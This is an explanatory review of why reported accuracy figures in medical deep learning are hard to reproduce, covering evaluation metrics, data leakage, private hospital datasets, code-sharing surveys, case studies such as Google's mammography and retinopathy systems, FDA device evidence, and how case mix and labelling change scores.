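# Reproducibility of reported accuracy in medical deep learning: private hospital data, preprocessing and small cohorts

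## What a reported accuracy figure measures and what reproducing it means

Medical deep learning uses neural networks with many layers to detect or predict disease from patient data such as MRI scans, microscope slides, photographs of the retina and recordings of the heart or brain. Papers in the field usually present a network with a figure for its performance, such as 96% accuracy, or an AUC of 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Very often, all the patients behind that figure come from one hospital, and only the research group can see their data. Researchers call such data an in-house or private dataset, and the patients in it the study's cohort. The review *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* reports that a substantial fraction of performance claims in that field are based on retrospective data from a single centre, with no test on patients from elsewhere.

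A reported accuracy figure is reproducible if another group, or the same group repeating the work, would get the same figure. That depends on what the figure measures, which in turn depends on many decisions the team makes before testing the network.

### From scans to a published figure

Imagine a typical study in which a hospital wants a network that detects a certain brain tumour. Its researchers pull the MRI scans of 1,000 patients from the archive and decide which patients to include, perhaps excluding blurred scans and patients without follow-up. Two radiologists label each scan as showing the tumour or not. These labels are the reference standard, a term that Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, prefer to "ground truth" because an expert's label can be uncertain. The team processes the images, divides the patients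 into groups of 700, 100 and 200, trains a network, keeps one version and publishes an accuracy figure.

The 700 patients are the training set. The network adjusts its internal numbers, often millions of them, until it makes few errors on these scans. The 100 are the validation set, which the team uses to decide when to stop training, how fast the network should learn and which design to keep. The last 200 are the test set, which the team should use only once, to measure the accuracy of the chosen version.

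Testing a model only on the patients it was trained on can greatly overstate its performance. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, repeatedly fitted a simple model of death after injury to samples of 200 to 10,000 patients, using four real predictors and ten that were pure noise. The model's AUC on the full data of 20,207 patients was 0.815. In small samples, the AUC measured on the training patients ranged from 0.7 to just under 1. A deep network has far more capacity to memorise its training data than this 14-predictor model.

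A hospital with few patients may use cross-validation instead of a single split. The team divides the patients into k groups, often five or ten, trains a network on all but one group, tests it on the group left out, and repeats until every group has been left out once. The published figure is the average score of these k temporary networks, so it measures the training procedure more than any one network that a clinic could install. An easy mistake to make in deep learning is to use the left-out group to decide when to stop training and then report the score on that same group, so that the same patients serve as both validation set and test set.

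Internal testing uses patients from the same source as the training data. Papers often describe a randomly chosen test set as independent, which Collins and colleagues call a misnomer because the training and test sets come from the same dataset. External validation means running the unchanged network on patients from a different hospital or source. It is less common, and *A systematic review of artificial intelligence in radiotherapy associated cardiovascular toxicity* found it in 11 of 34 imaging studies.

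Machine learning researchers usually use "validation" to mean choosing between versions of a model, while a doctor may take it as proof that the model works. Tejani and colleagues discourage the word and recommend "internal testing" and "external testing". The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting guideline for prediction models, uses "evaluation data" to avoid the ambiguity. A reader who sees "a validation accuracy of 97%" still has to work out which meaning the paper intends, because the team may have picked the network for that score.

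Data leakage happens when information from the test data reaches the model during its development, so the test no longer measures performance on new patients.

### One table of 200 patients

Suppose the team runs the chosen network on the 200 test scans, 40 from patients with the tumour and 160 from patients without it. The network gives each scan a score between 0 and 1, and the team treats every score above some cutoff as positive. The numbers of true and false positives and negatives form a confusion matrix.

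| | Network flags a tumour | Network flags nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour present | 32 (true positives) | 8 (false negatives) | 40 |
| Tumour absent | 16 (false positives) | 144 (true negatives) | 160 |
| Total | 48 | 152 | 200 |

Five of the usual measures follow directly.

| Measure | What it gives | Arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all patients classified correctly | (32 + 144) / 200 | 88% |
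| Sensitivity, or recall | Share of tumours that the network catches | 32 / 40 | 80% |
| Specificity | Share of tumour-free patients that it clears | 144 / 160 | 90% |
| Positive predictive value, or precision | Share of flagged patients who have a tumour | 32 / 48 | 66.7% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of sensitivity and specificity | (80% + 90%) / 2 | 85% |

The same results from the same network could appear as 88% in one abstract and 66.7% in another, depending on which metric each leads with. The 88% accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because a program that always answered "no tumour" would be right about 160 of the 200 patients, an accuracy of 80%, while missing every tumour. Its balanced accuracy would be (0% + 100%) / 2 = 50%. The rarer the disease, the higher the accuracy of such a program. Positive predictive value also depends on how common the disease is in the cohort.

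Unlike accuracy, AUC does not depend on the cutoff. It is the share of the 40 × 160 = 6,400 pairs of one patient with a tumour and one without in which the patient with the tumour has the higher score, with ties counting half. The confusion matrix determines the order of only some of these pairs. In 32 × 144 = 4,608 of them, the network flagged the patient with the tumour and cleared the other, so the order is correct. In 8 × 16 = 128 it did the reverse, so the order is wrong. The order of the remaining 1,664 depends on scores that the matrix does not contain. The AUC of this network could therefore lie anywhere from 4,608 / 6,400 = 0.72 to 6,272 / 6,400 = 0.98. The ends of that range require unusual orderings of the scores, but a reader still cannot calculate AUC from a published accuracy, or accuracy from a published AUC.

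Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, examined ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. At a cutoff of 10%, the model flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumours and 164 of the 460 benign ones. Its accuracy was 79% and its AUC 0.91. The low cutoff was a medical choice that accepts up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one. When they adjusted the model's probabilities to fit these women better, the AUC stayed the same because the order of the patients did not change, but accuracy at the 10% cutoff got markedly worse. They recommend reporting AUC alongside a check that the probabilities are right and an estimate of clinical benefit, and they warn against using accuracy to assess a model.

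Papers do not always follow this advice. *A two-stage deep learning framework with progressive feature fusion and attention mechanisms*, a paper on classifying retinal diseases, uses accuracy as its main metric while noting that uneven classes can make it misleading. Its formula scores each disease separately and counts a patient as correct when the network rightly predicts that they don't have that disease. With such a formula, a network that sorts patients into eight diseases and gets half of them wrong still averages 87.5%, because each mistake counts against only two diseases, the one the patient has and the one the network predicted. Accuracy figures from two papers can therefore differ by tens of percentage points solely because the papers use different formulas.

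### Three senses of reproducibility

Researchers use the word "reproducibility" loosely, as *Reproducibility of deep learning in digital pathology whole slide image analysis* points out. For medical work, the most useful division of its meanings comes from McDermott, Wang and colleagues in *Reproducibility in machine learning for health research* (2021). They had set out the same scheme under the name "replicability" in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019).

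Technical reproducibility means getting the same result from the same data and code. *Deep learning for blood glucose prediction* describes an attempt to reproduce eight published models, for which the researchers had to match the training and evaluation data, input features, handling of missing values, network design, data-splitting logic and metric. For models without released code, they had to rebuild all this from the description in each model's paper.

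A result is statistically reproducible if it survives resampled data or new random seeds. A seed is an arbitrary number that sets a network's starting state and the order in which it sees its training examples. Bosma, Peeters and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility of Training Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Analysis*, retrained strong published algorithms for three cancer tasks seven to ten times each on unchanged data. Between the best and worst run, AUC differed by 1.7% for lung nodules, 2.3% for prostate cancer and 3.8% for pancreatic cancer. They then compared runs of the same method using a standard statistical test. About 5% of these comparisons should have shown a significant difference by chance, but 26 of 174 (15%) did. If a paper reports a one-point AUC gain over another method after training its network once, the gain may be due to the choice of seed.

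Conceptual reproducibility means that the claim holds in a new but comparable setting. If the claim is that networks can find a certain type of tumour on MRI, they should also find it at a second hospital with its own scanners.

A private dataset blocks technical reproducibility for anyone outside the group. It also mostly blocks statistical reproducibility, because outsiders cannot redraw the split or retrain with new seeds on the same patients. The original team can do both and report the spread, but readers cannot check it. Conceptual reproducibility is still possible, because another hospital can run the network on its own patients if the team releases it, or train a new one if the paper describes the method well enough. If the result is disappointing, the second hospital cannot tell without the original data whether the first figure was wrong or the patients differ.

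McDermott and colleagues hold that a study needs all three senses to be fully reproducible. Wu, Wu and Sun (2026), in *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide*, argue that conceptual reproducibility may be neither achievable nor necessary, because a model can be valuable for one population even if it fails in others. They consider technical reproducibility indispensable because every other check starts from it. They also found that private datasets dominated medical AI papers in every year from 2018 to 2024. Technical reproducibility does seem indispensable for finding out why a model got its reported accuracy. But a doctor deciding whether to use a network on the next patient learns more from a test on local patients, which does not need the original data.

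Technical reproducibility doesn't guarantee a correct figure, because faulty code run on the same data returns the same faulty figure every time. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) therefore count a finding as reproducible only if the code and data are available and the analysis is correct. They rechecked papers on predicting civil wars in which complex models appeared to beat much older statistical ones. Leakage undermined that claim in every case, and nobody could have caught the errors by reading the papers. Outsiders often have only the paper to check when hospital data are private.

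### What counts as heavy preprocessing

Preprocessing is everything done to the raw data before it reaches the network, including choosing, cropping, cleaning, rescaling and duplicating images. Shrinking every image to the same size by a fixed rule is light preprocessing, and anyone can reproduce it. Preprocessing is heavy when its steps select, discard or estimate something, so that two competent teams following the same description in a paper would feed different data to the network.

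Brightness in brain MRI has no fixed unit and varies between scanners. A team will typically even out the brightness across each image, remove the skull, align the brain to a standard template and rescale the brightness values, and may then keep only the slices in which the tumour is visible. A digitised pathology slide can have billions of pixels, so software cuts it into thousands of tiles, discards blank glass and shifts the stain colours towards a reference slide. Sometimes a pathologist first outlines the tumour, and the software keeps only the tiles inside the outline. For an electrocardiogram, a filter removes slow drift and electrical hum, an algorithm splits the recording into hundreds of separate heartbeats, and a rule or a person removes the noisy ones.

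Cutting a scan into slices or a heart recording into beats turns one patient into many items, so accuracy per slice or per beat is not accuracy per patient. Some preprocessing steps also need a person who already knows the answer. For example, a clinic has no one to pick out the tumour slices before the diagnosis. Under the CLAIM checklist, a paper should report software versions and settings, the criteria for removing outliers, and whether anyone selected or cropped images by hand. If someone did, the paper should also explain how that step would work in practice.

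### Where a score can rise without a better model

At each stage of the imaginary study the published figure could climb while the network got no better at reading the next patient's scan.

1. Choosing the cohort. Leaving out blurred scans and doubtful cases makes the test easier. Kapoor and Narayanan cite autism research in which the exclusion of borderline cases removed the hardest diagnoses.
2. Inputs that give the label away. One model in their survey predicted high blood pressure from data that included the patient's blood pressure drugs. In images the giveaway can be a shortcut, a feature such as one scanner's image style that predicts the label in one dataset without being a sign of the disease.
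3. Preprocessing before the split. If the team fills in missing values, selects features or duplicates rare cases across the whole dataset, the test patients help to shape the training data.
4. The split itself, when slices from one patient, or plain duplicates, land in both the training set and the test set.
5. Picking the winner. A team can try several seeds, designs or random splits and publish whichever did best on the test set.
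6. A small test set. The 80% sensitivity above rests on 40 patients, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 90%, so luck alone can produce a handsome number.
7. The measure. The team can set the cutoff after seeing the test results, report accuracy where one class dominates, or count slices where a reader assumes patients.

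## How many published results outsiders can check

To check a study for any of these seven problems, an outsider needs the patient data, the code, or a description detailed enough to rebuild the work. Wu and colleagues counted how often medical AI papers supply data and code. They collected 528 papers from three conferences on machine learning in health care and 2,082 from PubMed, the main index of medical journals, all published between 2018 and 2024. They used a program to search each paper for the names of well-known public datasets and for links to sites such as GitHub, where researchers post code. They counted a paper as using private data if it named none of those datasets.

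By this count, private data made up roughly 65 to 75% of dataset use. Between 60 and 70% of conference papers used public data, compared with 25% of the journal papers from PubMed. Fewer than 20% of the PubMed papers linked to any code. Across the collection, 74% of papers either used private data or shared no code.

Wu and colleagues then checked the program by reading 30 randomly chosen papers themselves. It had marked 10 as using public data, 9 of them correctly, but it missed 6 of the 15 that really did, because researchers now use many public datasets that were not on its list. If it made errors at the same rates across the whole collection, a measured public share of 30% would correspond to a true share of 0.30 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 45%, and the private share would drop from 70% to 55%. This correction is rough because the sample was only 30 papers, and the true private share may be below half.

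The 74% figure holds up much better after the correction. A paper falls outside this category only if it has both public data and a code link, and 23 of the 30 hand-checked papers shared no code. Even if all 30 had used public data, 77% would still have been in the category. The figure stays high because of missing code, which the program counted accurately on average. The real situation may be worse, since a link counted as shared code even if the code was incomplete or wouldn't run.

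### Smaller counts in radiology

Other groups have looked at narrower sets of papers. Moassefi, Rouzrokh and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility of Deep Learning Algorithms Developed for Medical Imaging Analysis*, took every paper in one specialist journal, the *Journal of Digital Imaging*, that reported a new deep learning tool between January 2020 and January 2022. Burak Kocak and colleagues examined AI papers in radiology and nuclear medicine, and Health Imaging's *Lack of transparency in AI research limits reproducibility, renders work 'worthless'* gives their main results. A third count, which ESR's *Sharing is Caring* summarises, covers radiomics, a method that turns a scan into hundreds of numerical measurements and feeds these to a model. (ESR is the European Society of Radiology.)

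| Count | Papers | Data open to outsiders | Code or model files shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 2,610 on medical AI, 2018–2024 | 25–35% by program; half of 30 read by hand | 23% of 30 read by hand |
| Moassefi and colleagues | 80 on deep learning, 2020–2022 | 44% | 6% |
| Kocak and colleagues, in Health Imaging | 194 on radiology and nuclear medicine AI | about 18% | about 10% |
| Radiomics count, in ESR | 257 from leading journals, 2021–2022 | 6.2% | 7.8% |

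The percentages in the data column range from 6% to 50%, partly because the definitions differ. Moassefi and colleagues counted papers that used a public dataset, while Kocak and colleagues counted papers whose raw data a reader could get. The percentages in the code column are lower and vary less. Of the 80 studies that Moassefi and colleagues read, 35 used public data but only 5 published their code, so an outsider could have rerun at most 5 with the same data and program. Some of the links in the radiomics papers were already broken.

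### Why hospitals keep data private, and what a request brings

Privacy law is the usual reason hospitals don't release their data. In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) severely restricts the release of patient records, and other countries have their own rules. A hospital can de-identify its scans by removing anything that identifies the patient, but deleting names isn't enough. Ultrasound images often have the patient's details printed into the picture, and software can reconstruct a face from a head scan. Wu and colleagues point out that even after careful de-identification, someone may be able to match a record to the patient.

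Consent is another obstacle, because patients who agreed to a scan did not necessarily agree to let outside researchers study it. More than 89% of patients oppose sharing their data for secondary use, according to one earlier work cited by Wu and colleagues. An ethics committee often has to approve each release, a process Kocak and colleagues describe as slow and laborious. They add that careless sharing can harm the hospital's investments and its ownership of intellectual property. A large archive of scans with expert labels is worth money to a company, and the hospital may want to sell access or build its own product.

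Many papers state that their data are available on request, but meeting a request may involve a new ethics review, a contract and days of someone's time. Of the 194 papers that Kocak and colleagues examined, one had accessible private data.

The 2024 blog post *reporting concerns on data leakage* describes what happened to a breast MRI researcher who did ask. In 2023 the researcher was helping to review studies that try to predict from a pre-treatment scan whether chemotherapy will clear a breast tumour, which is very hard. In the largest study the review found, with 536 patients, a model using only clinical data reached an AUC of 0.827, and adding the scans raised this slightly. Yet a 2018 paper in the *Journal of Digital Imaging*, with 141 patients and no clinical data, reported an AUC of 0.98.

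The 2018 team cut its scans into 3,107 slices, about 22 per patient, and kept 20% of the data for testing. The paper does not make clear whether that 20% was made up of whole patients or single slices. If the team shuffled single slices, a typical test slice would have had about 17 other slices from the same patient in the training data, all with the same label. The network could then score well by matching the patient's anatomy to those slices and giving the same label.

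The 2018 team could have settled the question in one sentence. The researcher posted it on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers, in September 2023, then emailed the first author in November and again two weeks later, but never got a reply. In December the researcher contacted the journal, whose editors looked into the matter, left the paper unchanged and offered to consider a letter.

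The researcher did not have the original scans, so he or she tried a similar task on a public collection from Duke University, using 9,332 slices from 282 patients. When the data were split by patient, the network's AUC was below 0.5, so it had learned nothing that carried over to new patients. When they were split by slice, its score was nearly perfect. The experiment shows that a slice-level split can produce a figure like 0.98 on a task the network cannot do, though the post acknowledges that this does not prove the 2018 team split its data that way. Google Scholar listed 125 citations of the 2018 paper by April 2024. The 2018 team had still not responded when the letter appeared.

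### Google's breast screening system

In 2020, Scott Mayer McKinney and colleagues at Google described an AI system in *Nature* that reads mammograms, the X-ray images used in breast cancer screening. It outperformed radiologists in some settings, and the team reported that it also worked on populations it was not trained on. The team licensed the data from a British database and an American hospital system. It kept its code private because of "a large number of dependencies on internal tooling, infrastructure and hardware", and said its written description was detailed enough for others to replicate the work. The team responded to its critics but released little of what they wanted.

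Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, found that the published description of the system left out several hyperparameters, the settings that a team chooses before training. The system consisted of three networks, which judged single lesions, whole breasts and whole cases. The description gave the learning rate (how far a network adjusts itself after each batch of examples) for the breast network, but it gave neither the learning rate nor the length of training for the other two. It also omitted the settings for augmentation, the random changes that a program makes to training images, which can considerably affect the result.

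The critics accepted that the patient data might have to stay private, but they still wanted the code, even if it was awkward to run, and the trained model. If the data could not be public, they wanted the model's prediction and the correct label for each case, and some way for a few trusted investigators to see the data. Without such materials, they wrote, the paper had become the "promotion of a closed technology".

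*Nature* printed a reply from McKinney's team alongside the criticism. Any researcher could apply to use the British database, OPTIMAM, which was the larger of the two sources. Google had helped to fund it, and another group had already published results from it. The American scans belonged to the hospital system, so Google had no right to share them. The team supplied the missing hyperparameters in an addendum. Most of the system was built on open-source software that Google had already released, and the team said the remaining code, which moved data and ran the training on Google's own computers, was of "scant scientific value". The team also refused to release the model, because regulators would probably treat it as a medical device, nobody had settled who would be liable for its mistakes, attackers might extract details of the training patients from it, and the company needed to earn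 money from such work.

Google's reluctance to release a working cancer detector seems reasonable, but its case for withholding the code is weaker. Code poses few privacy risks, as Wu and colleagues also argue, and the part that loads the data is often where images are cropped and patients assigned to the training or test set, so a reader would look there first for leakage. The reply also did not directly address the most modest request, which was for the predictions and labels. Outsiders could have used these to recalculate the AUC, the sensitivity and their margins of error without seeing the mammograms. That would have caught errors in the statistics, though not leakage or poor labels.

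### Rebuilding a retinopathy detector from public images

Another way to check a closed study is to rebuild the system. Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), also at Google, trained a network to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in photographs of the back of the eye. They reported AUCs of 0.99 on two test sets. Their 118,419 development images came from EyePACS, an American screening programme, and three Indian eye hospitals. Neither the images nor the code was public.

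Voets, Møllersen and Bongo (2019) tried to reproduce Google's study with public data, choosing it partly because its method was described in unusual detail. They used the same network design and, like Google, averaged the predictions of ten networks. They trained and validated on 57,146 EyePACS images that the competition website Kaggle had made public. They tested on other Kaggle images and on Messidor-2, the public set of 1,748 photographs that Google had also used.

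| Test set and measure | Gulshan and colleagues | Voets and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| EyePACS images (a different sample in each study): AUC | 0.991 | 0.951 |
| Sensitivity / specificity | 97.5% / 93.4% | 90.6% / 84.7% |
| Messidor-2: AUC | 0.990 | 0.853 |
| Sensitivity / specificity | 96.1% / 93.9% | 81.8% / 71.2% |

The table gives each system's sensitivity and specificity at the cutoff its team chose so that it would miss few cases. On Messidor-2, the rebuilt system would raise 288 false alarms per 1,000 healthy images, compared with 61 for Google's, and would also miss more disease.

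Voets and colleagues gave four possible reasons why their results differed from Google's. Their images had a single grade each, whereas Google had paid eye doctors to grade its images several times. Google's hyperparameters may have suited Google's data better than theirs. The original study or the reproduction might contain an error. They could not tell which reason was responsible.

Hyperparameters probably mattered. Google had not published them when the reproduction began, and the first attempt reached AUCs of 0.94 and 0.80. After Google released many of the settings, Voets and colleagues retrained their networks and got the better figures in the table. The number of images was probably not the problem, because Google's own experiments showed little gain beyond about 40,000 and the reproduction trained on more than that. Blurred and badly exposed images made up about a fifth of the Kaggle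 set, but removing them from the training data did not help.

The original team suggested further reasons in private correspondence. A network trained only on the Kaggle images might adapt too closely to their cameras and patients, which in Google's experience could lower AUC by as much as 10%. That would explain why the rebuilt system did so much worse on Messidor-2 than on images from its own source. The two studies also used different labels for the same public Messidor-2 photographs. Google had a private grade for each image, while the public grades were for each patient and took the worse of the two eyes. A healthy eye could therefore be labelled as diseased, and a network that correctly called it healthy would be marked wrong.

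Voets and colleagues did not think their result refuted the original. Other groups had built accurate retinopathy detectors by then, and in 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed one of them, IDx-DR, onto the market. The claim that networks can detect this disease had conceptual support, in the previous section's sense, but the figure of 0.99 remained unconfirmed.

### Rebuilding from the description alone

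The retinopathy team lacked the original data. In *Deep learning for automatic brain tumour segmentation on MRI*, Gryska, Björkman-Burtscher and colleagues (2022) tested whether a good written description is enough to reproduce a method's results. They programmed two published methods for segmentation (marking the outline of a tumour on a scan) from the published information and repeated the original tests of each. An earlier assessment had judged both methods reproducible, according to Gryska's thesis *Automatic tumour segmentation in brain images* (2022).

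Gryska's team tried to reproduce two methods and succeeded with one. They could not reconstruct the other's preprocessing because the paper described it in too little detail. Two attempts are too few to show much about how often reproduction fails, but the failure shows that a paper can satisfy accepted reporting criteria and still leave out something essential. Gryska proposed changing a widely used checklist so that it would cover the missing detail.

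The team then tested the method that worked, using scans from its own hospital. It scored each outline with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area that both the computer and the expert marked, divided by the sum of the two marked areas. The coefficient ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The average was 0.77 for fast-growing gliomas, 0.73 for slow-growing ones and 0.61 for meningiomas, which grow from the membranes around the brain. Sensitivity, here the share of the tumour that the method found, was 0.88, 0.83 and 0.71 respectively. Some of the low scores came from errors in preprocessing, though a hospital that saw only the final scores might have blamed the network.

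### What the public can see of commercial products

Companies that sell medical AI do not have to publish a paper about it. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, 2026) looked for public evidence on every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. The count in the title depends on a particular chain of records.

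The paper reports that the FDA's summary pages gave a number from ClinicalTrials.gov, the American register of clinical studies, for 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%). Of those 34 trials, 12 had posted results on the register, 12 had led to a peer-reviewed paper, and 3 had a main endpoint that mattered directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to live independently. Another 28 measured only diagnostic accuracy or used a similar indirect measure, which did not count as such an endpoint. The paper describes all 34 trials as prospective, meaning they followed patients forward in time, but its own breakdown lists 4 as retrospective.

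Abulibdeh and colleagues found no registered trial for 1,323 devices, but those devices may still have been tested. They also ran an automated search of PubMed for device names together with words such as "mortality", but they did not look systematically for unregistered studies, could not open every FDA summary, and had no access to companies' private tests. Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, in which a company must show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale but does not have to run a new clinical trial.

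Broader searches find more studies. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, searched by product and company name and found at least one peer-reviewed paper for 272 of 691 devices (39.4%). Hayes (2025), in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices*, reports a count in which 505 of 903 devices (55.9%) had a clinical performance study available when the FDA cleared them. These figures are compatible with the 12 papers that Abulibdeh and colleagues found, because those had to come from a registered trial.

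Missing information in the FDA's public summaries makes a product's accuracy harder to check than the lack of trials does. Of the 691 summaries that Lin and colleagues read, 24% gave the device's sensitivity, 6.2% its AUC and 4.8% its accuracy, so most gave outsiders no accuracy figure to check. Fewer than half gave the number of patients or samples in the test, and the median among those that did was 300. The FDA may know more than it publishes, since it has its own channels for monitoring devices.

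Lin and colleagues found that 1.6% of the devices cleared before 2021 had test data online, compared with 28.4% of those cleared later. The share with a peer-reviewed paper fell from 43.7% to 31.9%, although there had been less time to publish papers on the newer devices.

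## Why scores from different hospitals' datasets cannot be ranked

Suppose two hospitals each report the accuracy of a tumour detector, one 90% and the other 85%, and both did the work properly and released their code. A reader cannot conclude that the first detector is better, because each figure also depends on the patients in the test set, who labelled them and the cutoff. A cohort's case mix is its make-up by disease frequency, severity, age, other illnesses and equipment, and a different case mix alone can change a score substantially.

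### How common the disease is

In a hypothetical example, one model that catches 90% of ill patients and clears 80% of healthy ones is run unchanged on two cohorts of 1,000 people.

| | Half are ill | 5% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 450 of 500 | 45 of 50 |
| Healthy patients cleared | 400 of 500 | 760 of 950 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.805 |
| Positive predictive value | 450 / 550 = 0.82 | 45 / 235 = 0.19 |
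| Accuracy of always answering "healthy" | 0.50 | 0.95 |

Accuracy equals sensitivity times the share of ill patients plus specificity times the share of healthy ones. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* explains that accuracy therefore falls as a disease gets rarer if sensitivity is higher than specificity, and rises if specificity is higher. For example, a model with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 would have an accuracy of 0.85 in a cohort where half the patients are ill, and 0.895 in one where 5% are.

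Differences in prevalence can reverse a ranking. A second model with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.79 is worse than the first on both measures, yet its accuracy is 0.82 on a cohort where half the patients are ill. The first model's accuracy is 0.805 on a cohort where 5% are ill.

*Answer or Defer?* (2026), for example, used slices from BraTS, a public collection of brain tumour MRI, to test general-purpose AI models that answer questions about images. In their natural mix, about 70% of the slices were positive, and 17% of the "yes" answers from one model, Gemma-4-12B, were wrong. Reweighting the same slices so that 10% of the total was positive raised the share of wrong "yes" answers to 81%.

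Disease frequency is the easiest of these effects to correct for. Given the sensitivity and specificity, a reader can recalculate the table above for any clinic. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* corrected a dataset with far more cancers than real screening produces by duplicating the healthy examinations or giving them more weight until the ratio of cancers to healthy examinations matched that of real screening. But this correction relies on sensitivity and specificity staying the same across cohorts, and often they don't.

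### How ill the patients are

A model that finds 98% of severe cases and 70% of mild ones has a sensitivity of 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.70 ≈ 0.92 in a cohort where 80% of cases are severe. In a cohort where 20% are severe, its sensitivity is 0.76.

The same software can score differently depending on the mix of cases in a dataset. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial product on chest X-rays of patients lying on their backs at a Tokyo hospital. The software found 97.4% of large pneumothoraces (pockets of air between the lung and the chest wall) and 44.9% of small ones, for an overall sensitivity of 61%. At those rates, its sensitivity would have been 87% in a cohort where 80% of the pneumothoraces were large and 55% in a cohort where 20% were.

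Specificity also depends on what is wrong with the patients who do not have the disease. The software raised 19 false alarms on 340 lungs without a pneumothorax. Ten came from skin folds and four from emphysema, a lung disease that leaves air pockets. Young volunteers who could stand for their X-rays would have produced few of these.

AUC does not depend on how common a disease is, because it compares one ill patient with one healthy patient, but it does depend on how severe the cases are. If a severe case scores higher than a random healthy patient 99% of the time and a mild case does so 80% of the time, the AUC is 0.95 when 80% of cases are severe and 0.84 when 20% are.

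van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, separates diagnosis from prognosis. In diagnosis, the disease causes the findings. If hospitals differ only in how many ill patients they see, AUC stays put and the model's probabilities go wrong. In prognosis, the patient's characteristics cause the outcome, so a hospital with a different spread of ages gets a different AUC even when the probabilities are right. Data on cardiovascular prediction models bore out the prognosis half: AUC varied more for prognostic models when other groups tested them. But only 16 of the 1,170 tests concerned diagnostic models, so there is little evidence for the reassuring half. It also requires ill patients to look alike everywhere, which the Tokyo patients show is a lot to ask.

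### Clear-cut patients and healthy volunteers

In the extreme case, a study compares patients who have an obvious, advanced form of a disease with healthy people. This design is convenient because both groups are easy to find and their labels are not in dispute, but it leaves out the patients a doctor would need help diagnosing. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, use the term spectrum bias for a cohort that does not represent the range of possible patients. *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases* describes this bias in research on the brain and spinal cord, where teams develop models on well-characterised cases and healthy controls although real patients arrive with an uncertain diagnosis.

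Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) tried to measure how much such choices add. They took 487 studies of medical tests from 31 meta-analyses, which each combine the results of several studies into one average, and compared the diagnostic odds ratios of studies that had different designs but examined the same test. This ratio is the odds of a positive result in an ill patient divided by the odds in a healthy one. For the model in the table above, it is (0.9 / 0.1) / (0.2 / 0.8) = 36.

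Studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls had odds ratios 4.9 times as high as studies of ordinary clinical cohorts. At that ratio, a test with a sensitivity and specificity of 86% would appear to have 93% of each. The estimate is very uncertain. It comes from five studies of two tests, one with a severe overestimate and one with a much smaller effect, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 37.3, which includes no effect. Rutjes and colleagues had firmer evidence on two milder and more common practices. Collecting data retrospectively, as most studies of hospital archives do, was associated with odds ratios 1.6 times as high (1.1 to 2.2), and not taking patients consecutively with odds ratios 1.5 times as high (1.0 to 2.1).

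The tests in that work ranged from questionnaires to scans, and all of them predate deep learning, so the effect sizes may not carry over. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis*, a 2026 meta-analysis on the death of bone tissue in the hip, found the opposite pattern. Eight studies with healthy controls had a pooled sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 93%, while four studies whose controls had other diseases reached 95% and 96%. With only twelve studies, which also differed in their scans and networks, other factors could easily have outweighed the type of control. I still expect healthy controls to raise reported accuracy, in line with most of the literature. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* (2013) found consistent evidence that case-control designs affect accuracy estimates, as do the reference standard and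 the frequency and severity of disease.

### Who decides which patients are ill

Labels come from several sources. A biopsy is the most trustworthy for many cancers, but doctors order one only for patients they already suspect, so a cohort with biopsy labels has too few easy healthy cases and too few cancers that nobody noticed. A single reader costs less but makes mistakes, some of which a consensus of several readers removes. Software that mines old radiology reports can label a whole archive in an afternoon, but Varoquaux and Cheplygina point out that a follow-up report may omit an already known finding, which leads the software to label an abnormal scan as normal.

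The choice of which abnormalities to count can change a score several-fold. Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, tested two commercial products on 1,707 chest X-rays and used CT, which shows far more, to establish which abnormalities were present. CT confirmed 3,573 abnormalities. Radiologists could see 1,981 of them on the X-ray, and only those counted towards sensitivity. Of 783 lung nodules, 588 were not visible on the X-ray and were excluded. A product that found 80% of the visible nodules and none of the others would score 80% under this rule, but 20% if every nodule on CT counted.

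Both rules are defensible, since most of the invisible nodules were under 6 mm, but studies use both. Nakamura and colleagues counted every pneumothorax on CT, while Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues removed 6 of their 26 because there was too little air to see, so the two sensitivities are not comparable. The retinopathy photographs in the previous section had the same problem with their two sets of grades.

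Label errors lower the measured score of even a perfect network, by an amount that also depends on case mix. Suppose the labels are right except that they mark 2% of healthy people as ill. In the cohort of 1,000 with 50 ill patients, that adds 19 false cases. A perfect network would flag only the 50 who are ill, so its measured sensitivity would be 50 / 69 = 72%. In the cohort with 500 ill patients, the same labelling error rate would give it 98%.

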